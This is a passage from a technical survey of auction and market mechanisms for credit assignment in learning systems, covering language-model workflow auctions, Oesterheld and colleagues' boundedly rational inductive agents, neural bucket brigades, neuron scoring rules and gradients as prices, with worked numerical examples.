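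The experiments used rooms connected by doors. The system first learned to open doors A, B and C in order, and then one of the three correct doors changed. Repeating this with two other arrangements of decisions gave nine transfer tasks, each run ten times. The baselines were PPO with one network for all actions and PPO with a separate network for each action. All three methods learned the original tasks about equally fast, but the society adapted fastest in all nine transfers.

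The gap was widest when only the last door changed. The society then needed 13.9 times fewer samples than ordinary PPO and 6.1 times fewer than PPO with separate networks. With separate networks, errors at the last door disrupted the earlier choices, which the system had to relearn. But the society took six hours to process ten million samples, while PPO took three, so the society's advantage in computing time was about half as large.

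In another test, each system learned one task, then a second that used different actions, and then returned to the first. The society relearned the first task more than ten times as efficiently as ordinary PPO, but PPO with separate networks did equally well, so separate parameters alone seem to have prevented the forgetting. The experiments did not include ordinary one-step Q-learning with a separate network for each action, so they cannot show how much the auction itself contributed.

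### Language-model workflows without exact duplicates

If two copies of the component *finish* both bid 10, the winner pays 10 for a turn worth 10 and makes no profit. Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) object in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* that nobody would enter such a market, or copy their own agent to compete with it. Their objection applies to markets between separate owners, but inside one learning system the designer can create the duplicates, and components cannot decline to take part.

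Gemp and colleagues replace the duplicates with imperfect competitors, which do similar jobs but differ in their prompts, running costs or access to documents. The language models stay frozen, but each component learns what a turn is worth and what fraction of that to bid. The cost of running a model counts as a negative reward, so a component must earn enough from the next sale to cover it.

A simulated network of translators showed what happens without competition. A direct translation from French to English cost $0.50, while going through Spanish cost $0.02, and a completed task earned $1. With one translator per route, some states had only one interested buyer. Under the credit-conserving rule, that buyer paid nothing, and under the first-price rule it learned to bid almost nothing. Translators earlier in the chain could not cover their costs and went bankrupt, which left other states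 with a single buyer, until the market collapsed. Under the plain Vickrey rule, the platform had to cover the missing payments, which came to $0.88 for a single sale at the Spanish stage.

Giving each route several translators with slightly different costs restored the cheap route. Gemp and colleagues chose first-price auctions for their later experiments, because these need no subsidy and pass on more money than the credit-conserving rule.

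### How much a first-price auction can lose

Switching to first-price auctions removes the incentive to bid truthfully. Gemp and colleagues prove no new theorem about the effect of this change, but cite a companion paper, *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026). If the bidder with the highest value bids too far below that value, a bidder with a lower value wins. In equilibrium, the winner's value may on average be as little as 1 − 1/*e*, or 63%, of the highest value.

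The guarantee improves when the best bidder has a close rival. If at least two bidders always value the turn at a fraction α of the average highest value or more, the limit rises to

(1 − 1/*e*) + α/*e*,

which is 82% for α = 0.5. Competition keeps the winning bid above this floor, and the general limit applies only to the value above it.

The losses were much smaller when Trivedi and colleagues simulated auctions among 110 language models on a dataset of over 30,000 prompts. The auction achieved 99.2% of the best possible value, and still achieved 98.8% when the solver picked an approximate equilibrium with low value. Sending each type of prompt to the model that was best on average for that type achieved 89.4%. In markets of four models, the loss was 5.1% with one strong model and three weak ones, but 0.8% with two of each.

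These results concern single auctions. In a chain of auctions, shading also reduces what earlier components earn, even if the right component wins every turn. Suppose five components act in sequence, a correct answer earns 1, and each component bids 80% of what it expects to receive, ignoring costs and discounting. The last bids 0.80, the fourth bids 0.64, and so on back to the second, which bids 0.41. The first component receives only that 0.41 for its work. If its model cost 0.5 to run, it would not bid, even though the system would gain from its work.

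### Learning how much to shade

Gemp and colleagues tested four ways of learning the shading. The most successful, mirror descent, lowers the fraction after a win and raises it after a loss. PPO instead learns by comparing each profit with a running average. As rivals raise their bids, even a win brings less than the average, so PPO penalizes the winning bid and ends up bidding too low.

The other two methods estimate the lowest fraction that would win. Thompson sampling draws a random value from this estimate, so it loses about half the time even when the estimate is centred correctly. The fourth method picks the fraction with the highest expected profit. If it bids below its estimate and loses, the loss only confirms the estimate, and the method stops learning too early. In the translation network, these two methods performed poorly with two competitors per route, but all four methods succeeded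 with four competitors.

### Results with language models

In News Market, components answered questions about 1,000 invented corporate and scientific controversies. Each of four document archives was open to two components with different search prompts, and other components wrote the final answer. HotpotQA is a benchmark whose questions each require facts from two of ten paragraphs. A separate component read each paragraph, and three more competed to answer. The baseline for both tasks was a single agent that alternated between reasoning and looking things up.

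| | Market, mirror descent | Single agent, same model | Single agent, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Market, % correct | 73.4 | 48.4 | 78.8 |
| News Market, cents per task | 0.102 | 0.035 | 1.060 |
| HotpotQA, % correct | 85.0 | 84.8 | 91.2 |
| HotpotQA, cents per task | 0.344 | 0.042 | 1.677 |

On News Market, the market came close to the larger model's accuracy at about a tenth of the cost. On HotpotQA, it was only as accurate as a single agent using the same model, and it cost eight times as much. With PPO instead of mirror descent, the market's accuracy was 40.0% on News Market and 58.0% on HotpotQA, both below the single agent's.

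About 94% of the market's cost on HotpotQA came from a central assessor, a language model that rates from 0 to 10 how useful each component would be next. The components base their bids on these ratings, so the market leaves much of the decision about who should act to the assessor. In News Market, the assessor's prompt even specifies when the answering component should receive a high rating. Gemp and colleagues do not test a system that simply activates the highest-rated component, so it is unclear how much the auction contributes. The single agents also had no training on the tasks, while the components learned their bids over many episodes.

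Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems, provides a closer comparison. Some components proposed solutions, others checked or revised them, and one could submit the current answer, so the auction decided whether another revision was worthwhile. With bids trained by PPO, the market solved 74.8% of held-out problems with an average of 0.28 revisions each. A language model instructed to decide when to revise solved 72.6% with 0.24 revisions, and always revising twice solved 71.8%. The differences were statistically significant, but this market also relied on an assessor, and the reported computation includes only revisions.

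## Auctions among hypotheses that promise a reward

The auctions described so far judge a component by its profit, so a component can do well by bidding less than it expects to earn. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) treat a bid as a promise that the system can check. Each component, called a hypothesis, recommends an option and promises a reward for taking it. The theory defines rational choice by how an agent responds to these promises over a long series of decisions.

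In each round *t*, the agent sees a finite set of options, takes one and receives a reward *r*ₜ between 0 and 1. It doesn't observe the rewards that the other options would have given, and the theory doesn't assume that those rewards exist. The agent also states an estimate *e*ₜ of its reward. A hypothesis likewise recommends an option and promises a reward *h*ₜ. The set of hypotheses could contain every program that runs within a time limit, or every neural network of a certain size.

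The theory addresses the same difficulty as logical induction, but for decisions instead of beliefs. Suppose one option pays the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π and another pays 0.6 for certain. Under standard Bayesian theory, the agent should compute the digit and then choose, which is almost certainly infeasible. An agent that can't predict the digit should presumably take the 0.6.

### No overestimation and coverage

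The first requirement is no overestimation. For any positive margin, however small, the average of *e*ₜ − *r*ₜ over the first *T* rounds must eventually stay below that margin as *T* grows.

The other requirement, coverage, concerns hypotheses that promise more than the agent's own estimate. A hypothesis outpromises the agent in a round if *h*ₜ > *e*ₜ. The agent tests a hypothesis by taking the option it recommends, and the hypothesis's record is the sum of *r*ₜ − *h*ₜ over its tests. If it promised 0.9 three times and the rewards were 0.2, 0.2 and 1, its record is −1.3. The agent covers a hypothesis if one of two conditions holds:

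- the hypothesis outpromises the agent in only finitely many rounds;
- its record, read off in the rounds where it outpromises the agent, falls without bound.

Oesterheld and colleagues call an agent a boundedly rational inductive agent (BRIA) if it never overestimates in the limit and covers every hypothesis in the set.

Either requirement is easy to meet alone. An agent can avoid overestimating by always estimating 0, whatever it chooses, and it can cover every hypothesis by always estimating 1, the most any hypothesis can promise. To meet both requirements, an agent must estimate at least as much as the credible hypotheses promise and then earn that amount.

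If an agent ignores promises and follows whichever hypothesis has earned the highest average reward, it can favor a worse hypothesis because it tested the hypotheses on different problems. Suppose the agent chooses between 0.3 and 0.4 in even rounds and between 0.6 and 0.9 in odd rounds, and receives the number it picks. One hypothesis always recommends the larger number, and another recommends the smaller number in odd rounds. If the agent tests the better hypothesis only in even rounds and the worse one only in odd rounds, their averages are 0.4 and 0.6, so the worse one looks better. With promises, the better hypothesis promises 0.9 in odd rounds, and its past promises have all been kept, so the agent has no grounds for rejecting it. Random testing would also remove the bias, but Oesterheld and colleagues wanted a theory that does not depend on a source of randomness.

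### The decision auction

A first-price auction produces such an agent. Every hypothesis holds some wealth, and each round runs as follows.

1. Each hypothesis bids its promise or its entire wealth, whichever is less.
2. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends, and adopts the winning bid as its estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.
4. Every hypothesis receives a small allowance of new money.

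Suppose one option always gives a reward of 0.5 and another always gives 0.2. One hypothesis recommends the first option and correctly promises 0.5. Another recommends the second option and promises 0.9, which is too high. Both hypotheses start with a wealth of 2, and the allowance is still too small to matter.

| Round | Exaggerator's wealth | Exaggerator's bid | Winner | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
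| 1 | 2.0 | 0.9 | exaggerator | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 0.9 | exaggerator | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | exaggerator | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | honest hypothesis | 0.5 |

From round 4 on, the honest hypothesis pays 0.5 and gets it back. The exaggerator still promises 0.9, but it can't win again until its allowance has added 0.3 to its wealth. It then loses that money in a single round.

The allowance lets new and unlucky hypotheses bid. Each hypothesis's total allowance must grow without limit, while the average amount handed out per round, across all hypotheses, must shrink to zero. One schedule that meets both conditions gives hypothesis number *i* an allowance of 1/(*n* *i*²) in round *n*. If the exaggerator is hypothesis number 1, it receives about 14 over a million rounds. Since each win costs it at least 0.3, it can win only about 50 times. Unlike the Hayek machine, this system needs outside money,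 but it restricts how quickly that money enters.

The proof that the auction meets both requirements is mostly bookkeeping. No hypothesis pays more than it has, so no wealth is ever negative. Total wealth equals the total allowance minus everything the winners have lost, which means that the losses can't exceed the allowance:

Σ (*e*ₜ − *r*ₜ) ≤ total allowance.

Under the schedule above, with all wealth starting at zero, the right-hand side is at most 12.3 after 1,000 rounds, so the agent overestimates by at most about 0.012 per round on average. After a million rounds, this bound is about 0.00002.

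The argument for coverage concerns a hypothesis that outpromises the agent infinitely often, meaning that its promise exceeds the agent's estimate. If it ever stopped winning for good, its allowance would eventually lift its wealth above 1, enough to bid its full promise. It would then win the next time it outpromised the agent, because the agent's estimate is the highest bid. It must therefore win infinitely often. Whenever it outpromises the agent, its wealth must also be below its promise, and therefore below 1. Since its total allowance grows without limit, it must have lost nearly all of that money in tests, so its record must fall without bound.

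The auction needs little computation beyond running the hypotheses, since it only has to find the largest bid, whereas a logical inductor has to search for a consistent set of prices. If the hypotheses run within some time limit, the agent needs that much time multiplied by a factor that can grow as slowly as the designer likes. The extra factor is necessary because, if the agent ran within the same limit as the hypotheses, one of them could simulate it and, whenever the agent's estimate was below 1, recommend a different option and promise 1. The agent would never test that hypothesis and so would fail to cover it.

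### A distant digit of π

Suppose that in round *t* the agent chooses between a payment equal to the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of π and a sure payment *x*ₜ that varies from round to round. Two kinds of hypothesis determine what a BRIA learns.

One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly *x*ₜ. Its record is 0 no matter how often the agent tests it, so it can outpromise the agent only finitely often. After some round, the agent's estimate is therefore always at least *x*ₜ.

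Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises slightly less than ½, say 0.45. If the agent has no way of predicting the digits, the average reward per test is ½, so the record rises by an average of 0.05 per test. After 10,000 tests the record should be near 500, typically within about 50. The agent therefore cannot keep rejecting this hypothesis, or one that promises 0.49 or 0.499. The proof would not work with a promise of exactly ½, because chance would sometimes push the record far below zero, and the agent could reject the hypothesis at those times.

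The agent's estimate must therefore approach at least the larger of ½ and *x*ₜ, and its average reward must match its average estimate. If *x*ₜ alternates between 0.3 and 0.6, the agent must average 0.55. It would average 0.45 by always taking the sure payment and 0.5 by always taking the digit. It can reach 0.55 only by taking the digit when *x*ₜ is 0.3 and the sure payment when *x*ₜ is 0.6, so it does this in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds.

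### An offer that pays only those who refuse it

In another of their examples, one option gives a reward of ½ for certain. The other gives 1 if the agent's own program, run on this same problem, chooses the certain ½, and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows a fixed program can never get the 1, because choosing the second option makes its reward 0.

A deterministic agent that knew all logical facts and always chose the better option could not exist here. If it knew it would refuse the offer, it would also know the offer was worth 1, and would accept. If it knew it would accept, it would know the offer was worth 0, and would refuse.

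The auction avoids the contradiction because it uses only the rewards the agent receives. A hypothesis that recommends accepting the offer and promises 1 receives 0 and loses its whole bid every time it wins. A hypothesis that recommends the sure payment and promises ½ always receives ½. The agent's estimate must therefore reach ½, and only the sure payment yields enough reward to support that estimate, so the fraction of rounds in which the agent accepts the offer goes to zero.

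### What a BRIA is sure to earn

The argument about the sure payment holds generally. Suppose that in every round some option pays at least *L*ₜ, and that an efficient program can find that option and compute *L*ₜ. Then a BRIA's average reward is, in the long run, at least the average of *L*ₜ. If one option is to decline to bet and lose nothing, the agent avoids Dutch books in the limit, meaning that no series of bets can keep draining its money.

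If some option is instead a lottery whose mean can be computed efficiently, the agent's average reward is at least the average of those means. This holds with probability 1 for truly random lotteries. It also holds for pseudo-random ones, such as the digits of π, provided that no feasible rule for choosing rounds in advance picks out a set with a different average. This condition must cover rules that use as much computing time as the agent, which is more than any one hypothesis has, because the agent's schedule for testing hypotheses is itself such a rule. If that schedule happened to test a sound hypothesis only on rounds where the digit of π is zero, the hypothesis would get a bad record.

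These are lower bounds on the average reward, so the agent can do better. If a hypothesis finds a pattern in the lottery, its higher promises will hold up when tested, and the agent will have to match them.

### Why not minimise regret?

Bandit algorithms face the same kind of choice and also observe only the reward of the option they take. The usual standard for them is regret. In an interview with Filan (2023), Oesterheld called this a compelling criterion but objected to how it treats rewards that the agent did not receive. Computing regret means holding the payoffs fixed and asking what another choice would have earned. But when the payoffs depend on a prediction of the agent's choice, a different choice would have changed the payoffs.

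An offer that pays only those who refuse it is an example of the effect. The table lists the share of rounds in which a deterministic agent accepts the offer, and the regret per round.

| Share accepted | Agent earns | Always refusing "would have earned" | Always accepting "would have earned" | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| ½ | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

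The agent with the lowest regret earns half as much as the one that always refuses. No deterministic agent can get its regret below 0.25. If the environment can't predict the random draws, algorithms such as Exp4, a standard method for bandits with expert advice, can reduce regret to zero by choosing at random. An agent that accepts with probability ½ then earns ½ on average from either option.

The objection also applies to agents that randomise. Oesterheld and colleagues give a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a predictor sets the payoffs according to what it expects the agent to do. If the agent takes the first option with probability *p*, that option pays 1/4 + *p*/2 and the second pays *p*/4 more. The agent earns 0.75 with a regret of 0.25 at *p* = 1, and only 0.25 with no regret at *p* = 0. Minimising regret therefore leads to the lowest possible reward. A deterministic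 BRIA learns to take the first option, because the agent always receives 0.75 when it follows a hypothesis that recommends this option and promises that reward.

Philosophers disagree about what is rational in Newcomb's problem. Some would take the second option because the payoffs are already set when the agent chooses. In such cases BRIAs generally agree with evidential decision theory, which values an option by the reward an agent can expect given that it takes that option. Anyone who rejects that theory will not accept the example as an argument against regret.

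Regret has two advantages over the BRIA criterion. Its bounds show how fast the shortfall shrinks, and they hold for algorithms that people already use. But a basic regret bound compares the learner with one expert followed throughout, while a BRIA can combine specialists. A hypothesis that works for only one kind of problem can promise 0 in all other rounds, so it never risks money on them.

Neither standard protects a learner whose experiments do permanent harm. *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games* describes an environment in which the learner loses nothing while it repeats its first action, but loses 1 in every round after it switches. A learner that tries both actions ends up far worse off than one that never experiments. After the switch, both actions lead to the same loss, so a round-by-round comparison shows no regret. A BRIA could suffer this permanent loss and still meet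 both of its requirements.

### Games between BRIAs

Two BRIAs can play a Prisoner's Dilemma against each other in which each gets a reward of 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 1 and the other gets 0. Defecting gives a higher reward whatever the other player does, and regret-minimising learners end up defecting.

Either player can guarantee 0.2 by defecting, and a BRIA must earn at least that much in the long run. The folk theorem of Oesterheld and colleagues applies to any pattern of joint play, such as mutual cooperation, that gives both players more than each could guarantee alone with a fixed choice. For any such pattern, there are two BRIAs whose play settles arbitrarily close to it.

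The proof constructs the two agents. Both always estimate their reward at 0.4. In 90% of rounds, they cooperate and test nothing. In the remaining rounds, one player tests hypotheses that promise more than 0.4, while the other defects. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 1 then earns 0.2, so its record falls by 0.8. One that recommends cooperating earns 0. The record of every such hypothesis therefore keeps falling, which justifies the agent in rejecting it. If the test rounds are divided equally between the players and between the two actions, each player averages 0.575, which is above its estimate, so neither overestimates.

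In the folk theorems for repeated games, players cooperate because they fear later punishment, but these agents care only about the current round. The timing of the tests sustains their cooperation, since each agent tests defection only when the other is defecting too. The two agents have to coordinate this timing, and the theorem does not show that two separately built auctions would do so.

Oesterheld told Filan that two exact copies of the decision auction would learn to cooperate. A hypothesis that wins in one copy also wins in the other, so recommending defection brings a reward of 0.2 and cooperation brings 0.6. If the agents differ, a hypothesis may recommend defection in rounds where the other agent cooperates, and the agents stop cooperating. In his experiments the agents generally learned to defect, although the hypotheses were simple and did not try to coordinate across the two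 auctions. He also said that some versions of the paper derive Nash equilibrium under extra assumptions, and that he was unsure which result describes what such agents would naturally do.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reaches a similar division through beliefs instead of auctions. Its agents predict their own actions along with everyone else's. Two identical agents can each believe that both will cooperate. Both then do, so nothing they observe contradicts the belief. If the agents instead believe their own choices are unconnected with those of others, they approach a form of Nash equilibrium. In both theories, cooperation in a single round depends on a link between the two agents' choices.

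### The price of testing and the wait for results

A BRIA tests a hypothesis by doing what it recommends. It must keep testing even hypotheses that have always failed, as long as they promise more than the agent's own estimate, because their failures might have been bad luck. These tests become rarer but never stop, so the agent's choices converge only in frequency. If it had to name a fair price for a coin flip every day, it would eventually answer ½ almost always, but it would also give every other available answer infinitely often.

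The size of the allowance determines how long a good hypothesis must save before it can bid high. Under the schedule 1/(*n* *i*²), hypothesis number 10 would need about 3 × 10²¹ rounds to save up a bid of 0.5 from its allowance alone, though it could reach that amount much sooner by winning early rounds with low bids. A designer with only 100 hypotheses could give each of them 1/*n* in round *n*, so that all could afford a bid of 0.5 from the start. But the limit on overestimation would then be 0.75 per round after 1,000 rounds, which is almost no limit. It would fall to 0.0014 only after a million rounds.

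The theory also judges each choice by its immediate reward, so it ranks an option that yields 0.9 now and nothing for the next thousand rounds above one that yields 0.8 every round. Oesterheld suggested letting hypotheses promise the discounted sum of future rewards and paying the winner gradually as those rewards arrive, but he had not analysed this in detail. A hypothesis with a ten-step plan would have to allow for losing control partway. If each turn after the first had a 5% chance of being used to test another hypothesis, the plan would run to the end only 63% of the time, and the hypothesis would have to promise less.

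A hypothesis that buys the right to a whole plan may bid too little if it can be forced to resell. Suppose a plan pays 0.9 or 0.3 with equal probability, and everyone learns which halfway through. The plan is worth 0.6 on average, so a hypothesis could pay up to that much for it. But if the owner must sell to anyone who offers slightly more than it paid, a rival will buy only after good news. An owner that paid 0.6 then ends up with about 0.6 or 0.3, an average of 0.45, so the plan would lose the first auction to a sure payment of 0.5. Competition among the rivals would raise the resale price and reduce the problem. Letting the owner refuse to sell would avoid it, but a hypothesis that was rich early on could then buy plans cheaply and shut out better hypotheses.

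Every reward must also arrive by a fixed time. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that decision problems of this type can therefore depend only on logical questions that a finite check can settle. For example, a reward can depend on a remote digit of π but not on whether a program runs forever, because no finite wait could confirm in general that a program never stops.

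A smaller gap appears when a designer replaces the huge set of hypotheses with a practical population. Coverage corrects for hypotheses that promise too much, but not for those that promise too little. If the only hypothesis that recommends an option worth 0.9 promises 0.4, a BRIA may keep choosing an option worth 0.5 forever. In the full theory, another efficient program recommends the same option and promises more. A population of ten or twenty prompted language models may contain no such program. The regret bound of Qi and colleagues assumes that this case does not occur.

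## Neurons and layers as traders

In the auctions of the last three sections, each component was a rule, a program, a language model or a fixed action with its own bidding policy. The parts of a neural network also pass results to one another, and several researchers have treated single connections, neurons or whole layers as traders.

### Connections that pay one another

Schmidhuber's *A Local Learning Algorithm for Dynamic Feedforward and Recurrent Networks* (1989) turned Holland's bucket brigade into a learning rule for neural networks. He wanted each connection to change using only recent information from nearby units, as connections in the brain appear to do. Backpropagation doesn't meet this condition because it needs a separate pass that carries errors back through the whole network.

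In his neural bucket brigade, a unit is either on or off. All units except the input units belong to small groups, and only the unit with the largest total input in each group switches on. Every connection has a positive weight, which is also its money.

Suppose an input unit switches on hidden unit *j*, which then helps to switch on an output unit. The connection from *j* to the output gives up a fraction λ of its weight. That amount goes to the connections that had just switched *j* on, in proportion to what each contributed. If the output was correct, the environment adds some weight to the connections that led to it. When unit *j* is on, the weight of an active connection from *i* to *j* therefore changes by

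Δ*w*ᵢⱼ = −λ*w*ᵢⱼ + (its share of *j*'s input) × λ Σ *w*ⱼₖ + payoff,

where the sum runs over the units *k* that *j* has just helped to switch on. Connections from input units pay too, but there is nothing behind them to receive the payment, so weight leaks out of the network there. Apart from this leak and the payoffs, the total weight stays constant.

Suppose λ = 0.005 and the first two connections in the chain have weights of 1 and 1.2. Each time the chain runs, the first connection loses 0.005 and receives 0.006, so its weight gradually approaches 1.2. In Schmidhuber's experiments the payoff was also 0.5% of the weight, so a connection to a correct output broke even and one to a wrong output lost 0.5% of its weight.

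The update has the same form as Holland's, with the weight in place of a rule's strength. Schmidhuber likewise interpreted each payment as a prediction of the income that would follow, as in temporal-difference learning. He had no proof that the weights converge, and doubted that the update follows the gradient of any sensible overall error.

Schmidhuber's first test was XOR, in which the correct answer is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Over 20 runs, the network needed an average of 155 presentations of each pattern to find a solution, but most solutions broke down with further training. Finding one that still worked after 100 more training steps took about 674 presentations per pattern. In a harder test, eight patterns had to pass through a bottleneck of three two-unit groups, which has exactly eight possible states. The network found complete solutions but no stable ones until he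 added a fourth group. In *Learning Algorithms for Networks with Internal and External Feedback* (1990), he estimated that the rule was about as fast as backpropagation on XOR and about ten times slower on the bottleneck.

He traced the instability to the competition within groups. Losing units keep their weights, and rivals often have almost equal inputs. For example, one unit might beat another by 2.00 to 1.99 on a pattern. If the loser then gains 0.02 while helping to classify a different pattern, it may win the next time the first pattern appears and produce the wrong answer.

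### A scoring rule for a neuron

Balduzzi, whose work on neurons and scoring rules came up earlier, starts from a simplified model of a brain cell. The neuron fires when the total weight of its active inputs exceeds a threshold θ. Let *x*ᵢ be 1 if input *i* is active and 0 otherwise, and let the utility μ measure how good it is for the neuron to fire in the current situation. A chemical signal such as dopamine could supply it. The neuron's reward is

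*R* = μ × (Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ − θ) if it fires, and 0 if it does not.

Maximising this reward alone would let useful weights grow without limit. Balduzzi therefore defines the neuron's score as its reward minus a penalty, which represents the resources that strong connections consume. In the simplest version, the penalty is Σ *w*ᵢ²/(2η), where η is a positive constant.

A small increase in *w*ᵢ raises the reward by μ whenever input *i* is active and the neuron fires, and raises the cost by *w*ᵢ/η per unit of weight. At the best weight these balance on average, so

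*w*ᵢ = η × average of (μ × *x*ᵢ × *f*),

where *f* is 1 if the neuron fires and 0 otherwise. Suppose a neuron has one input, which is active half the time, and firing then has an average utility of 0.6. With η = 4, the best weight is 4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.2. If θ = 0.4, the average score at that weight is 0.06.

Balduzzi's main theorem states that the score is a proper scoring rule. The neuron's "report" consists of its weights and the set of inputs on which it fires, and the score is highest when the weights match the formula above. Balduzzi defines the correct set of inputs as the one that maximises the score, so that part of the theorem is true by definition, and its substance is the formula for the weights. With an entropy cost, the weights are instead proportional to the exponential of η times the average, and with a linear cost every weight ends up at 0 or 1.

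The theorem needs an assumption that Balduzzi calls "no nasty surprises". Raising a weight may make the neuron fire on inputs it did not respond to before, which might be harmful. Balduzzi assumes that, for a small enough increase, this harm is less than the gain that prompted the increase. Without the assumption, the weight could rise and fall forever.

Learning can also stop at a poor solution. If the weight in the example starts at 0.3, the neuron never fires, so it never receives a reward, and the cost pushes the weight down to 0. A weight of 0 satisfies the formula because the average is 0 for a neuron that never fires. The weights therefore accurately record utility only for inputs on which the neuron already fires.

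Balduzzi also describes each connection as a trader that pays the cost of its weight and receives μ*w*ᵢ when its input is active and the neuron fires. But no other trader receives this payment, and the payouts do not build up into a balance that could limit later trades.

### Estimating usefulness from feedback

Most neurons in a large network don't act on the environment directly, so in Balduzzi's scheme they get their utility from the neurons they supply. If neuron *k* receives input from neuron *j*, the weight *w*ⱼₖ records how much utility *k* obtains when both fire. The usefulness of a spike from *j* is the sum of these weights over the downstream neurons that fire with *j*. If three downstream neurons have weights of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 on their connections from *j*, and only the first two fire, the spike has a usefulness of 1.4.

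Neuron *j* has no access to those weights, but feedback connections let it detect when the downstream neurons fire. It uses the total input from these connections as its utility μ, and learns their weights with the same kind of rule as its other weights. Each feedback weight settles at η times the average input that *j* receives from upstream over the moments when both *j* and the downstream neuron fire.

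A feedback weight can differ from the forward weight it stands for. Suppose *j* and *k* fire together 20% of the time and η = 5. Suppose also that when they fire together, *k* obtains an average utility of 0.9 and *j*'s average input is 1.5. The forward weight is then 0.9 and the feedback weight is 1.5, so *j*'s estimate of its usefulness to *k* is too high. Balduzzi gives a formula for this error but no limit on its size.

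He tested the idea in two simulated visual tasks. One network followed a target along the edge of its visual field, and the other moved its centre of vision towards an object. Only the motor neurons received rewards and punishments, so the neurons between them and the sensors had to learn from feedback.

| Task | Layers that learn | Correct actions, % | Correct actions per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
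| Following a target | motor layer only | 95 | 243 |
| Following a target | all | 98 | 672 |
| Centring an object | motor layer only | 93 | 80 |
| Centring an object | all | 95 | 207 |

Compared with middle layers that did not learn, learning from feedback had little effect on accuracy but more than doubled the number of correct actions. The results do not show whether feedback works better than another learning rule. Averaged over 20 runs, the forward and feedback weights were almost identical, so the neurons' estimates of their usefulness were good in these tasks. Balduzzi also altered the model for the experiments, for example by periodically setting a fixed number of the strongest weights in each layer to 1 and the rest to 0.

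A signal about usefulness might also travel backwards along the nerve fibre. Harris (2008), in *Stability of the fittest*, hypothesised that when adults learn, recent changes to a neuron's inputs become stable if its output connections grow stronger. Such a signal resembles a payment from the neurons that use the output. It would preserve a change that has already happened, but unlike a gradient it would not indicate which change to try next.

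### Trading the whole state or its parts

In the auctions for control, the winner buys the entire state of the problem. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh call this a deep market. In their wide market, each component buys only some of the goods that make up the state, such as a quantity of iron ore, and turns them into other goods. Many components can then act at once, and none has to value the entire state.

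This requires that a component's action affect only the goods it owns, so that adding up the components' holdings gives the new state. A factory's stock of ore meets this requirement better than a robot's position, which affects almost everything else the robot does. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh say it is not yet clear how standard reinforcement-learning problems could take this form. They also suggest a wide market of language models that bid to read parts of a shared text, which would allow more precise payments for each contribution.

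Their theorem on neural networks states that for any fully connected network with the ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with 0, some deep market computes the same output. The proof treats each layer as a single trader. It uses a population that contains a component for every possible setting of a layer's weights, and gives wealth only to the components whose weights match the network's. These components win the auctions and apply their layers in order.

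The theorem shows that a market can reproduce the forward pass of a network whose weights are already known, but not that trading would find those weights. A layer with 20 weights, each limited to ten values, would have 10²⁰ candidate components, and the bankruptcy of one would not indicate which weight to change. The paper reports no experiments. For practical systems, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest training by backpropagation and using a market only to change the network's structure, or letting each component adjust its own parameters by backpropagation.

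### A gradient that acts as a price

The link between prices and backpropagation is stronger. *Competitive Markets as Distributed Backprop* (Wentworth, 2018) described it for a chain of producers, and Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh extended it to many goods. If a component knows what its outputs will sell for, the most it should pay for a little more of an input is

price of input = Σ (extra output per extra unit of input) × (price of that output),

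where the sum runs over its outputs. This is the chain rule, which backpropagation applies layer by layer.

Take a network with two inputs, *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 2, and two hidden units:

*h*₁ = *x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂ = 2 and *h*₂ = 2*x*₁ − 0.5*x*₂ = 1.

Both values are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. The output is *y* = 1.5*h*₁ + *h*₂ = 4. The target is 6, and a consumer at the end of the chain has the utility −½(6 − *y*)², which is now −2. This utility rises with output at a rate of 6 − *y* = 2, so the price of output is 2.

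One more unit of *h*₁ would produce 1.5 units of output, so its price is 1.5 × 2 = 3. The price of *h*₂ is 1 × 2 = 2. One more unit of *x*₁ would produce 1 unit of *h*₁ and 2 of *h*₂, worth 3 + 4 = 7. One more unit of *x*₂ would add half a unit of *h*₁ but remove half a unit of *h*₂, which is worth 1.5 − 1 = 0.5.

| Good | Quantity | Price | Quantity × price |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | 1 | 7 | 7 |
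| *x*₂ | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| *h*₁ | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| *h*₂ | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| *y* | 4 | 2 | 8 |

Raising *x*₁ by 0.01 confirms its price. The output becomes 4.035 and the utility rises by about 0.069, close to 7 × 0.01.

These prices are gradients with respect to the values passing through the network, but training needs gradients with respect to the weights. In the post *price recursion is the rational theory of reward*, each layer adjusts its weights to increase its own profit, treating prices and the quantities of its inputs as fixed. The weight from *x*₂ to *h*₁ multiplies an input of 2, so raising it by a small δ produces 2δ more of *h*₁, which sells for 6δ. The gradient of the consumer's utility with respect to that weight is also 6. If every weight moves by 0.01 times its gradient, the output rises to 4.43 and the utility rises from −2 to −1.23.

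The match holds only for small steps. At fixed prices, the layer's revenue rises in proportion to the weight, so a layer that maximised its profit would make the weight infinite. The prices must be recalculated after each step, and they also differ between training examples. If the next example had the same inputs but a target of 3, the price of output would be −1, and the component that supplied it would have to pay the consumer to take it. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's price equation assumes that a component can predict what its goods will sell for, which is much easier when prices are stable.

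Treating each neuron as a trader, instead of each layer, introduces a further difference. One more unit of *x*₁ is worth 3 to the first hidden neuron and 4 to the second. In an ordinary market, a unit of ore goes to only one buyer, so its price would be at most 4. A network sends the same value of *x*₁ to both neurons, so the gradient with respect to *x*₁ is the sum, 7. Economists would treat *x*₁ as a public good, for which each user pays its own price.

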